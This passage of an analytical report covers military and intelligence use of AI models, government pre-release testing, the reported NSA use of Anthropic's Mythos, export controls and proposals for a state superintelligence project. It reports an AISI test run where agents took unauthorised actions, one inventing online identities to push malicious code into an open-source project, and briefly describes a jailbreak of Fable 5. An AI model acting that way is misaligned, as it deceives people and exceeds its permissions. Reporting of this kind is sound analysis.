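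Adapting a model like this takes far less work than creating one. The researchers downloaded weights that Meta had already spent heavily to train, then trained the model further on military dialogues, about 100,000 of them according to Reuters. Even if each ran to 1,000 words, that would be 100 million words, a tiny fraction of what Meta had used. Training on this scale can teach a model military vocabulary and the form of a good answer, but is unlikely to improve its reasoning much. Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, told Reuters she doubted the researchers had achieved much with so little data.

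GZERO Media quotes the researchers' list of future uses for ChatBIT, which includes intelligence analysis, strategic planning and "command decision-making". *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) says ChatBIT seemed to do well in demonstrations and to beat comparable models. Tom's Hardware reported that it reached around 90% of the performance of GPT-4, then one of the best models. But OODA Loop notes that the researchers didn't explain how they defined performance or whether the army had put ChatBIT into service. A small model may well come close to GPT-4 on a narrow set of military questions chosen by its makers and still be much worse at almost everything else.

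ChatBIT is therefore good evidence that people in the PLA's research system were studying how to use American open models, but not that any Chinese commander has consulted one. Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, limited his claim to research, calling ChatBIT the first substantial evidence that PLA researchers were "systematically researching" such models for military purposes.

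Meta's licence prohibited military uses, warfare and espionage, and the company said the PLA's use was unauthorised, but it had no way to recall the downloaded copy. Meta also dismissed the model as outdated, which was true but would matter less if the same people could download its successors.

Days later, the company was promoting Llama for American national security work. Fortune (2024) called the timing "slightly awkward". Meta's policy chief, Nick Clegg, argued that if America didn't set the worldwide standard for open models, China would. This argument has some force, because most of the world will use whichever open models are best, and the PLA soon had good Chinese ones. Acen (2025), in *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, points out that international forums on AI have paid little attention to military uses of open models. A treaty would be hard to enforce for the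 same reason as Meta's licence, because inspectors couldn't easily find a copy of a model on a closed military network.

### Tenders that name DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong open model called R1 in January 2025, under a licence that allows almost any use. In October 2025 Reuters reported on hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, and found about a dozen tenders from PLA bodies that year that mentioned DeepSeek. Only one mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. In June an unnamed US official had told Reuters that purchasing records of the PLA and related defence organisations contained more than 150 references to DeepSeek, a figure Reuters couldn't verify. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Reuters counted tenders it had seen from PLA bodies, while the official counted references across a much wider group. The official also accused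 DeepSeek of willingly helping China's military. The tenders don't prove this, because an army can use an open model without its developer's help, as the ChatBIT researchers had done with Meta's.

The largest reviews of Chinese purchasing come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University in Washington. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul and colleagues, examines 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and institutes won the most contracts, but a large share of the suppliers were private firms, many of them founded after 2010. A later CSET study reviewed thousands of the army's requests for proposals from the same two years, for products ranging from drones to software that helps commanders make decisions. Both studies cover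 AI in general, and most of the period came before DeepSeek's breakthrough, so their totals can't be read as counts of language models. Pakistan Today, which also carried the Reuters story on ChatBIT, cites an older CSET count, from 2023, of 370 Chinese institutions publishing on general AI. That figure is even less relevant because it measures research across the country, not purchases by the army.

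A tender shows only that an office wanted to buy something. Suppose a PLA unit asks for a program that uses DeepSeek to summarise reports from drones. It may receive no acceptable bids, or it may cancel the purchase and issue the same tender six months later, which makes one failed project look like two successful ones. If a company wins, the award notice shows that the two sides made a contract, but the software might fail its tests or sit unused because soldiers don't trust it. A tender that mentions DeepSeek may also require only that the program be compatible with it. A patent is weaker evidence still, since an inventor can claim a device that nobody has built.

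Reuters described a paper in which researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. The researchers were describing their own system, and its speed doesn't show whether its assessments were good. The state-owned arms maker Norinco advertised a military vehicle that it said runs on DeepSeek and can carry out support missions by itself, but this is a seller's claim about its own product.

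The PLA publishes only what it is willing to let others read, and it presumably buys its most sensitive systems through closed channels. Someone relying on public tenders may therefore overestimate how many ordinary projects succeed and miss the important ones completely. The tenders are most useful for showing what Chinese officers want and how quickly their interests change.

Some non-combat deployment is better established. In March 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that a PLA general hospital had approved DeepSeek to suggest treatment plans to doctors.

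Chinese officials have said very little about these reports. Neither the defence ministry nor the researchers and their institutions answered Reuters about ChatBIT. When foreign governments began restricting DeepSeek in early 2025, the foreign ministry said that China had never required companies to collect or store data illegally and never would. That statement addressed privacy but not the army's use of the model. In a position paper submitted to the United Nations in 2021, China urged states to be prudent about military AI and to keep weapons under human control. The American and Israeli armies make similar promises about human control, and China's is just as hard for outsiders to check.

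### France, Britain and NATO

European governments disclose more about their agreements with AI companies than about how they use the models. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, France's leading developer of language models. The agreement gives access to Mistral's models and services to all the armed forces and to several public bodies linked to the ministry, including the atomic energy commission. The ministry said the models would run on French infrastructure so that France keeps control of its data and tools. A framework agreement sets terms for later orders, so it doesn't show how many soldiers use Mistral's models or what they ask them.

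Britain has relied more on American companies. In September 2025 its defence ministry announced a £400 million contract for a Google cloud that can operate without an internet connection, and a partnership with Palantir worth up to £750 million over five years. Both companies can supply language models, but the deals cover much more than that, so their value is not a measure of how much British forces depend on any one model. British intelligence agencies are also developing their own language models, according to +972 Magazine.

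NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, the targeting and intelligence software that American forces later used against Iran. It completed the purchase in March 2025, about six months after setting out what it needed, which is very fast for an alliance of 32 countries. NATO said the system would provide language models and other AI to its operational command for tasks such as planning and combining intelligence. It didn't publish the price or, apparently, the name of the language model. The American version used Claude until the Pentagon ordered its removal. It isn't public whether NATO had to make the same change.

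### Which kinds of AI a supplier can cut off

These cases include states that trained a model themselves, adapted one that anyone can download, or bought a service. A supplier keeps much more power when the model runs in its own cloud than when it is installed on the customer's network, so the two kinds of purchase need to be considered separately.

| How the state gets its AI | Example | What a supplier can stop | What a supplier can't stop |
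|---|---|---|---|
| Trains its own model | Unit 8200's Arabic model | Chips, rented computing and outside expertise, where the state needs them | Use of the finished model |
| Adapts an open model | ChatBIT, Genie | Release of newer versions | Use of copies already downloaded |
| Buys a model for its own network | Claude Gov | New versions and technical support | Use of the installed model |
| Rents a service in the supplier's cloud | Unit 8200's storage and AI on Azure | The service itself | Use of data the customer has copied elsewhere |

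The supplier can shut off only the rented service. It therefore makes sense for France to run Mistral's models on French infrastructure, which also protects France if a foreign government orders a company to stop serving it. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcements about NATO and Britain whether Palantir or Google could disable what it has supplied. Google's offline cloud should be hard to disable remotely, but it would still need repairs and updates.

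An installed model eventually falls behind newer ones. A system that summarises reports might be useful for years, but one that searches for weaknesses in computer networks might be outdated within months of the enemy getting a better model. A supplier that can't turn off an installed model therefore still has some influence over a customer who wants the next version. Open models reduce that influence, because the customer can usually find another developer's release.

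Training a model is the most independent option and the most expensive, but it still involves some dependence on others. Unit 8200 needed engineers who had gained their experience at American companies. It had also moved its recordings to Microsoft's cloud, although one source said that buying its own servers would have cost considerably less. Unit 8200 could have avoided the 2025 cut-off by buying those servers.

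A refusal by one supplier hasn't stopped the Israeli army so far. After OpenAI turned Unit 8200 down, the unit began building its own model, and the army bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft. When Microsoft withdrew some of its services, the army turned to other companies. A supplier's refusal would matter more if its competitors also refused, or if no open model could meet the army's needs.

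## Government access to models before the public gets them

Most of the models that armies have bought or copied were already on sale or free to download in some form. The American and British governments also get access to some models before the public does, usually for safety testing. In 2026 Anthropic built a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used it, and the US government began to influence who else could use such models and when.

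### How pre-release testing works

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to new models before and after their release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. Meta was not among them. CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

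Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model that the public never gets, with some or all of its safeguards removed, because testers can't tell whether a model could write an attack program if it refuses to try. CAISI mainly looks for abilities that would help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Officials from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

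Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It tests models partly by putting them in a practice network and measuring how far they get through a long attack. AISI reported that in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations. In 2024, AISI argued that government testers can draw on national security knowledge that other testers lack. For example, a chemist without a security clearance may not know which step in making a nerve agent is the hard one, and so can't tell whether a model has revealed it.

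Neither institute can stop a release. They can tell a company what they found, but the company decides what to do. CAISI had no permanent legal standing as of May, so a future administration could close it fairly easily. One of its directors lasted only four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his past at Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In Britain, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July that AISI already gets early access to the main models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, though he didn't rule out a law.

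Government testing of models without their safeguards can also go wrong. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes 122 test runs that AISI carried out in late July with internet access and without the companies' cyber safeguards. In ten of them, agents took unauthorised actions. One agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real open-source project. The attempt failed, and AISI found no harm. AISI has since tightened its security.

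### Claude Mythos and the NSA

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but said it would not release the model to the public because of how well it could find and exploit software flaws. The company had reportedly warned US officials in March. About 40 organisations got access to search their own systems for weaknesses. Outside researchers questioned some of Anthropic's claims, but the model was clearly useful. Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla said it had used Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

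Anthropic named only 12 of the organisations. In April two unnamed sources said the NSA was using Mythos, and one said the agency was among the organisations Anthropic hadn't named, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was arguing in court at the time that Anthropic's products endangered national security. The White House was also negotiating wider federal use of the model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

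eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* relays a later Bloomberg story that the NSA had tried Mythos on Microsoft's software and liked its speed. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Engineers Deploy Inside NSA to Run Mythos Cyber AI* says the Financial Times then reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to support its use of the model, potentially for offensive operations against countries such as China and Iran. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* notes that it is unclear whether anyone has used the model in a live operation.

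Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has given the closest thing to official confirmation. He said on 11 June that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him Mythos got into "almost all" of the classified systems in a test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that no agency has publicly confirmed this. Warner is in a position to know, but he was describing a private conversation. The result may also be less alarming than it sounds, because the testers presumably gave the model a starting point inside these closed networks, which a foreign hacker would first have to obtain.

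The evidence behind reports that the NSA has used Mythos is therefore fairly good, but it is much weaker for reports that the agency has used Mythos for attacks. In August Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's talks with Anthropic about Mythos were inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. The Pentagon could answer that scanning a network under supervision is different from relying on a model in battle. But an agency that truly suspected Anthropic of sabotage would be reckless to let the company's software search its most secret systems for weaknesses.

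### How the government restricted two companies' models

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the NSA a formal role in testing models before release. Officials were to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability, and the NSA's director would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

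The order's 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. News reports often describe it as 30 days before public release, but the public may have to wait much longer. Mythos Preview went to its first partners on 7 April, and the public got a related model, Fable 5, on 9 June. If a future model followed the same schedule after a 30-day government period, the NSA could have it about three months before the public.

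The order was voluntary, but three days after Fable 5's release the government used a different power. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. US officials, AISI and others had tested Fable's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), but this voluntary testing didn't protect the company from a ban.

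The concern was a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. This is the company's own account, but the department's letter contained no specific details that would contradict it.

Export controls normally cover goods and technical information that leave the country or reach foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies three times since 2009 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in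 Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. DW cites a letter, seen by Reuters, in which the commerce secretary listed what Anthropic had promised in return, including to detect and address security risks proactively.

The government treated OpenAI more gently. According to one unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the White House asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. OpenAI confirmed in a blog post, quoted by Fortune (2026), that it had limited the launch at the government's request. *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6*, published by teiss, quotes chief executive Sam Altman as writing that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea",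 but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". After CAISI tested the model further, OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July.

A White House official denied that the government had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios (2026), citing the June order. The order states that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing, but this doesn't stop the Commerce Department from using other laws, as it had just done against Anthropic. OpenAI was formally free to refuse the request, but Anthropic's best models had just gone offline, so OpenAI had good reason to treat it as more than a suggestion.

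### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete but wouldn't say what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains that the benchmark and the threshold for covered models are classified, but the order doesn't classify the framework itself. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official told Axios.

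SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that officials met companies including Meta and Nvidia the next day. According to unnamed sources in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), the officials said at the meeting that they would not publish the framework, though they planned a public event to promote it. Some in the industry feared that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer for a review whose rules they hadn't read.

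Lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* objects that only the participating companies know the details. A Semafor columnist agreed that nobody would accept secret tests for cars or medicines, but suspected that the government had little to hide because it hadn't yet worked out how to evaluate these models.

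Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because, if the questions were public, a company could train its model to score just below the threshold, and foreign hackers would learn which abilities worry the NSA most. There is much less reason to keep secret the rules on what officials may do with a model during the 30 days. Under the order, access is supposed to come with requirements on confidentiality, security and "use". The public can't tell whether the framework lets the NSA test a model but forbids spying with it, though publishing such a rule would reveal no secrets.

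In late September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a separate AI accord, which the White House did publish. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reported that the companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. Each company picks and pays its auditor, so the accord adds no government access.

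| Arrangement | What the government gets | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI and AISI agreements | Early access to models, sometimes without safeguards | No |
| June 2026 order and August framework | Up to 30 days with a covered model before other partners | No |
| Export controls | The power to require a licence | Yes, in practice |
| September 2026 accord | Promises of internal controls and outside audits | No |

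### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that tests of their unreleased models had turned up weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. The two companies made their discoveries independently. The problem lies in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a programming mistake won't fix it. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected.

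They told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have not published their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell whether the government knew about the weaknesses days or months before the public did. The difference could matter to a spy agency, which can store encrypted messages now and read them once it has a working attack. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done this with the new findings, and a mathematical weakness can be real but still too slow or expensive to exploit.

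The NSA also asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their work on cryptography, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the agency wanted only small, tightly defined teams to do this work, in close coordination with the NSA. The two accounts are consistent if the pause was meant for everyone outside those teams. The companies appear to have continued, arguing that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

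The NSA has good reason to want few people involved, since a leaked method could expose banks and hospitals that haven't switched to the new standards. But the same arrangement would give a close view of the world's best code-breaking research to an agency whose job includes breaking codes. In public, at least, US agencies have favoured defence. On 2 December they called for faster upgrades, which remove the old weakness from each network that switches.

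### Why defence and attack need the same access

To protect software against a model like Mythos, a defender has to use the model as an attacker would. The defender runs it without the safeguards that block hacking, has it search real software for flaws, and has it prove each flaw is real by showing how to exploit it. This produces a list of flaws with working attacks, which an intelligence agency planning to break into the same software would also want.

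The two uses differ only in what the agency does with a flaw once it finds one. Suppose the NSA runs Mythos on a common email program and finds a flaw. If it tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer can issue a patch, and the flaw loses its value to attackers as customers install the patch. If the agency says nothing, it can use the flaw against a foreign ministry that runs the same program, but American users stay exposed to anyone else who finds it. The agency can also report most flaws and keep a few of the best.

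Patching is slow, so even an agency that reports every flaw it finds could exploit those flaws before they are fixed. According to the security researcher Patrick Garrity, fewer than 1% of the flaws found through Anthropic's programme for Mythos partners had been fixed by September. Human experts have to check each one, and some may turn out to be harmless.

The June order leans towards defence. It created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA among its partners, to confirm flaws and coordinate patches. But the order doesn't require the NSA to hand over every flaw it finds. Removing the NSA from testing wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because its British counterparts have said they got access to Mythos through AISI, a testing institute. They may have wanted it purely for defence, as AISI also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Still, intelligence services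 can get access that a company grants for safety testing, and only rules about use can control what they do with it.

### Should testing be compulsory?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

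Evaluators inside a laboratory could see models that the company uses internally but never sells, which a review tied to release would miss. They could also follow a model during training, when it may be easier to fix. Amodei's case for a law is stronger after June. Anthropic said that month that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic, which had lost its best models to an unexplained letter, has an obvious interest in such a process, but so do its competitors and customers.

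David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that leading firms shape their industry's rules to suit themselves. Compulsory testing could work that way, because a small startup, unlike Anthropic, can't afford to host government evaluators. A law could largely avoid this by covering only the most capable models, which few startups can afford to build. Trump had earlier postponed a broader version of the June order after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

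But the voluntary system also favours large companies. The three that commented on the draft framework knew its likely rules before anyone else, and the government helps decide which customers get a powerful model first. A published law would at least let smaller companies see what they have to do.

The civil-liberties objection is that safety testing could give spy agencies new tools. For example, an agency that tests a model's ability to search large collections of data also learns how to use it on records about Americans. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the June order as integrating AI into national security infrastructure, and puts "voluntary" in quotation marks. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray calls the order voluntary "in form" and notes that the NSA would run classified benchmarks. Making the tests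 compulsory would increase the risk, because a company could no longer withhold a model from an agency it didn't trust.

Giving the testing to a civilian body such as CAISI would help, but CAISI already lets evaluators from other agencies take part, and it needs their classified knowledge for some tests. The administration had also discussed having the Pentagon lead safety testing of AI for federal, state and local government, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). A law could instead let intelligence officers help with the tests but forbid their agencies to keep the model or use it for operations without a separate contract. An agency that wanted to spy with the model would then have to be open with the company about it. The law could also require the agencies to report the flaws they find, with exceptions reviewed by an independent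 body.

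## Proposals for a state-run superintelligence project

Since 2024, a prominent essayist and a congressional advisory panel have publicly argued that the US government should take charge of building the most advanced AI. They compare this to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that made the first atomic bombs. These proposals are one reason that a hidden superintelligence sounds plausible, but the official record so far contains only a science programme and a planning committee.

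### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI on how to control AI systems smarter than people, published a book-length series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its chapter on government, "IV. The Project", he predicts that the United States will have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. He expects superintelligence to follow by 2030.

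In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the AI companies to merge more or less voluntarily and form a joint venture with cloud providers and the US government, rather than simply be nationalised. The government would deal with the venture much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

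Aschenbrenner mainly predicts a state-run superintelligence project, but he also considers it the least bad option. He argues that a startup can't keep Chinese spies from stealing a model's weights, which would give them the whole model, and that companies racing each other would find it hard to delay a training run that looked unsafe. He also objects to company executives controlling what would be the most powerful military weapon in the world, which he compares to giving Elon Musk command of the nuclear arsenal.

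He expects officials to react to AI late and then very quickly, as they did with the atomic bomb. The physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and American officials spent months ignoring a British finding that a bomb was feasible before they started a full programme in December 1941. The shock that makes officials act on AI might be a model that can break into critical systems by itself.

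Anthropic's Mythos arguably provided that shock in 2026 with its reported success against classified systems. The government responded with more testing, export controls and a voluntary accord, but did not merge the laboratories. In September the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said American companies were ahead and that the Pentagon wanted to "harness" their commercial dominance, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

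The forecast could still come true, since it has up to two years left. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that its early date for AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. AI has advanced very fast since then, so the forecast's political predictions now look weaker than its technical ones.

Aschenbrenner's project would also be less secret than the Manhattan Project, on which he models it. He notes that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the earlier project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's leaders.

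### A recommendation to Congress

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, urged lawmakers to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every area of thought and able to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The Washington Times (2024) reported that the aim was to surpass anything China had made.

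The commission can't spend money or create a programme. It stressed partnerships between government and business but gave no specific investment strategy. Critics thought the commission had little evidence that China was racing towards AGI. If they were right, announcing an American crash programme might have prompted China to start racing.

Two years later, Congress has not publicly created such a programme. A foreign official who read only the commission's report might reasonably have expected one, which may be partly why the suspicion persists.

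### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to start the Genesis Mission. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), also likens the effort to the Manhattan Project, calling it "comparable in urgency and ambition". It puts the Energy Department in charge. The department's network of national laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project.

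The order directs the department to combine its supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models in one system, the American Science and Security Platform. If a team wanted a better battery, for example, a model could suggest thousands of compounds, simulations could narrow them to ten, and a robotic laboratory could make and test those and return the results to the model. The order lists fields such as biotechnology, nuclear fusion and semiconductors, and calls for "domain-specific" models. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American science.

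The order provides no money for this work, which is "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning the department can spend only what Congress has approved. The only expense the order assigns is the cost of publishing the order itself. The mission may still be serious, because such wording is standard and the laboratories already have computers and staff. But the order is not the start of the trillion-dollar project Aschenbrenner described.

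Some of the platform's work could be kept secret. The platform has to follow classification rules, and the energy secretary reports on it each year to the president, with no duty to publish. The Energy Department had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. The laboratories also do nuclear weapons work, so classified computing there would not be new, and it would not be evidence of a general-purpose AI weapon.

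### The Pentagon's steering committee

Congress has told the Pentagon to plan for AGI but has not told it to build AGI. Section 1535 of the defense act for fiscal 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), became law on 18 December 2025. It orders the defense secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's second-highest officer, lead the committee. Most of the other members are deputy service chiefs and under secretaries.

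The committee has to write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach or reach AGI. It also has to forecast which technologies might lead there, assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and work out how commanders could override an AI system. The section does not authorise it to train a model. If the offices that Congress knows about already had such a system, the department would have little need for much of this work.

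Senator Mike Rounds first proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Congress, 2025). The final name is vaguer, though AGI is still among the committee's duties. The law never defines AGI, as Lawfare points out, so members could disagree about what they are supposed to prepare for.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) notes that Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget and required it to meet only once every three months. It might therefore meet three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign of the committee by the end of June 2026, but this is weak evidence that it didn't exist, because the Pentagon doesn't have to announce it. If the government were in a hurry to build superintelligence, it would probably have given the committee dedicated staff.

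Some lawmakers want more, including Representative Harrigan of North Carolina, who in June 2026 proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" for the Pentagon in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The steering committee's report should be more useful to outsiders than any of these proposals, because the law requires the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part. The steering committee closes at the end of 2027.

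### "Super Intelligence" in official documents

The term "super intelligence" now appears often in federal documents because Trump ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The order, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one, so it covers even a chatbot that fills out travel forms. The newspaper explains the change as an attempt to improve AI's public image. Trump also told his science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, so the official meaning may change.

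The Pentagon has renamed its main AI office the Super Intelligence Office, but the office's mission hasn't changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the term "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate.

The job of the "Super Intelligence Force" is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. It is not a branch of the military, despite its name. Its four leaders include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no budget and no legal authority. Its first task is a report on AI's risks and opportunities,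 according to Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

### Would rivals let such a project finish?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a government that started a crash programme would have to worry about what other states might do to it. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI.

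Suppose the United States gathers its best researchers and chips at a site in the desert and announces that it will build superintelligence first. If China's leaders believe it, they have to expect that America will soon be able to overpower them, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear weapons. They then have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds, which they could do by corrupting the training run with a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bombing the data centre. American leaders would reason the same way about a Chinese project. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the threat of sabotage can deter each side from trying to dominate the other.

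Aschenbrenner sees the same danger but draws the opposite conclusion. He lists protection from sabotage "or outright attack" as one reason the government has to be involved. In another section of the 2026 defence act, Congress directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by other states, according to Lawfare. Senator Jim Banks wants the steering committee to study what sabotage of frontier models might look like, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026).

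Hendrycks and his co-authors make a good case that an open race would be dangerous. Their hope that deterrence will keep the peace is harder to accept, because a rival may not be able to tell how far a project has got. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, and an attack is easy to detect. Here the rival has to act before superintelligence exists, based on what it knows about someone else's unfinished software. Satellite photographs of a data centre can help analysts estimate its power use, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Researchers might also make a large advance on their existing machines by finding a better training method.

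Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. A state that underestimates a rival's progress waits too long, while one that overestimates it may start a war over an ordinary commercial data centre. If analysts correctly judge that each suspicious project has a 20% chance of being months away from superintelligence, and their leaders attack at those odds, four out of five attacks will hit a project that wasn't close.

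Spying would help keep deterrence stable by showing each state how capable the other's models are. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal their best models, and so learn how good they were. But his project would put researchers in a guarded building under constant monitoring. The better this security worked, the less China would know, and its leaders might well assume the worst. The secrecy he considers essential would therefore make deterrence less stable. Inspections could reassure both sides, but each would have to reveal some of what it was trying to protect.

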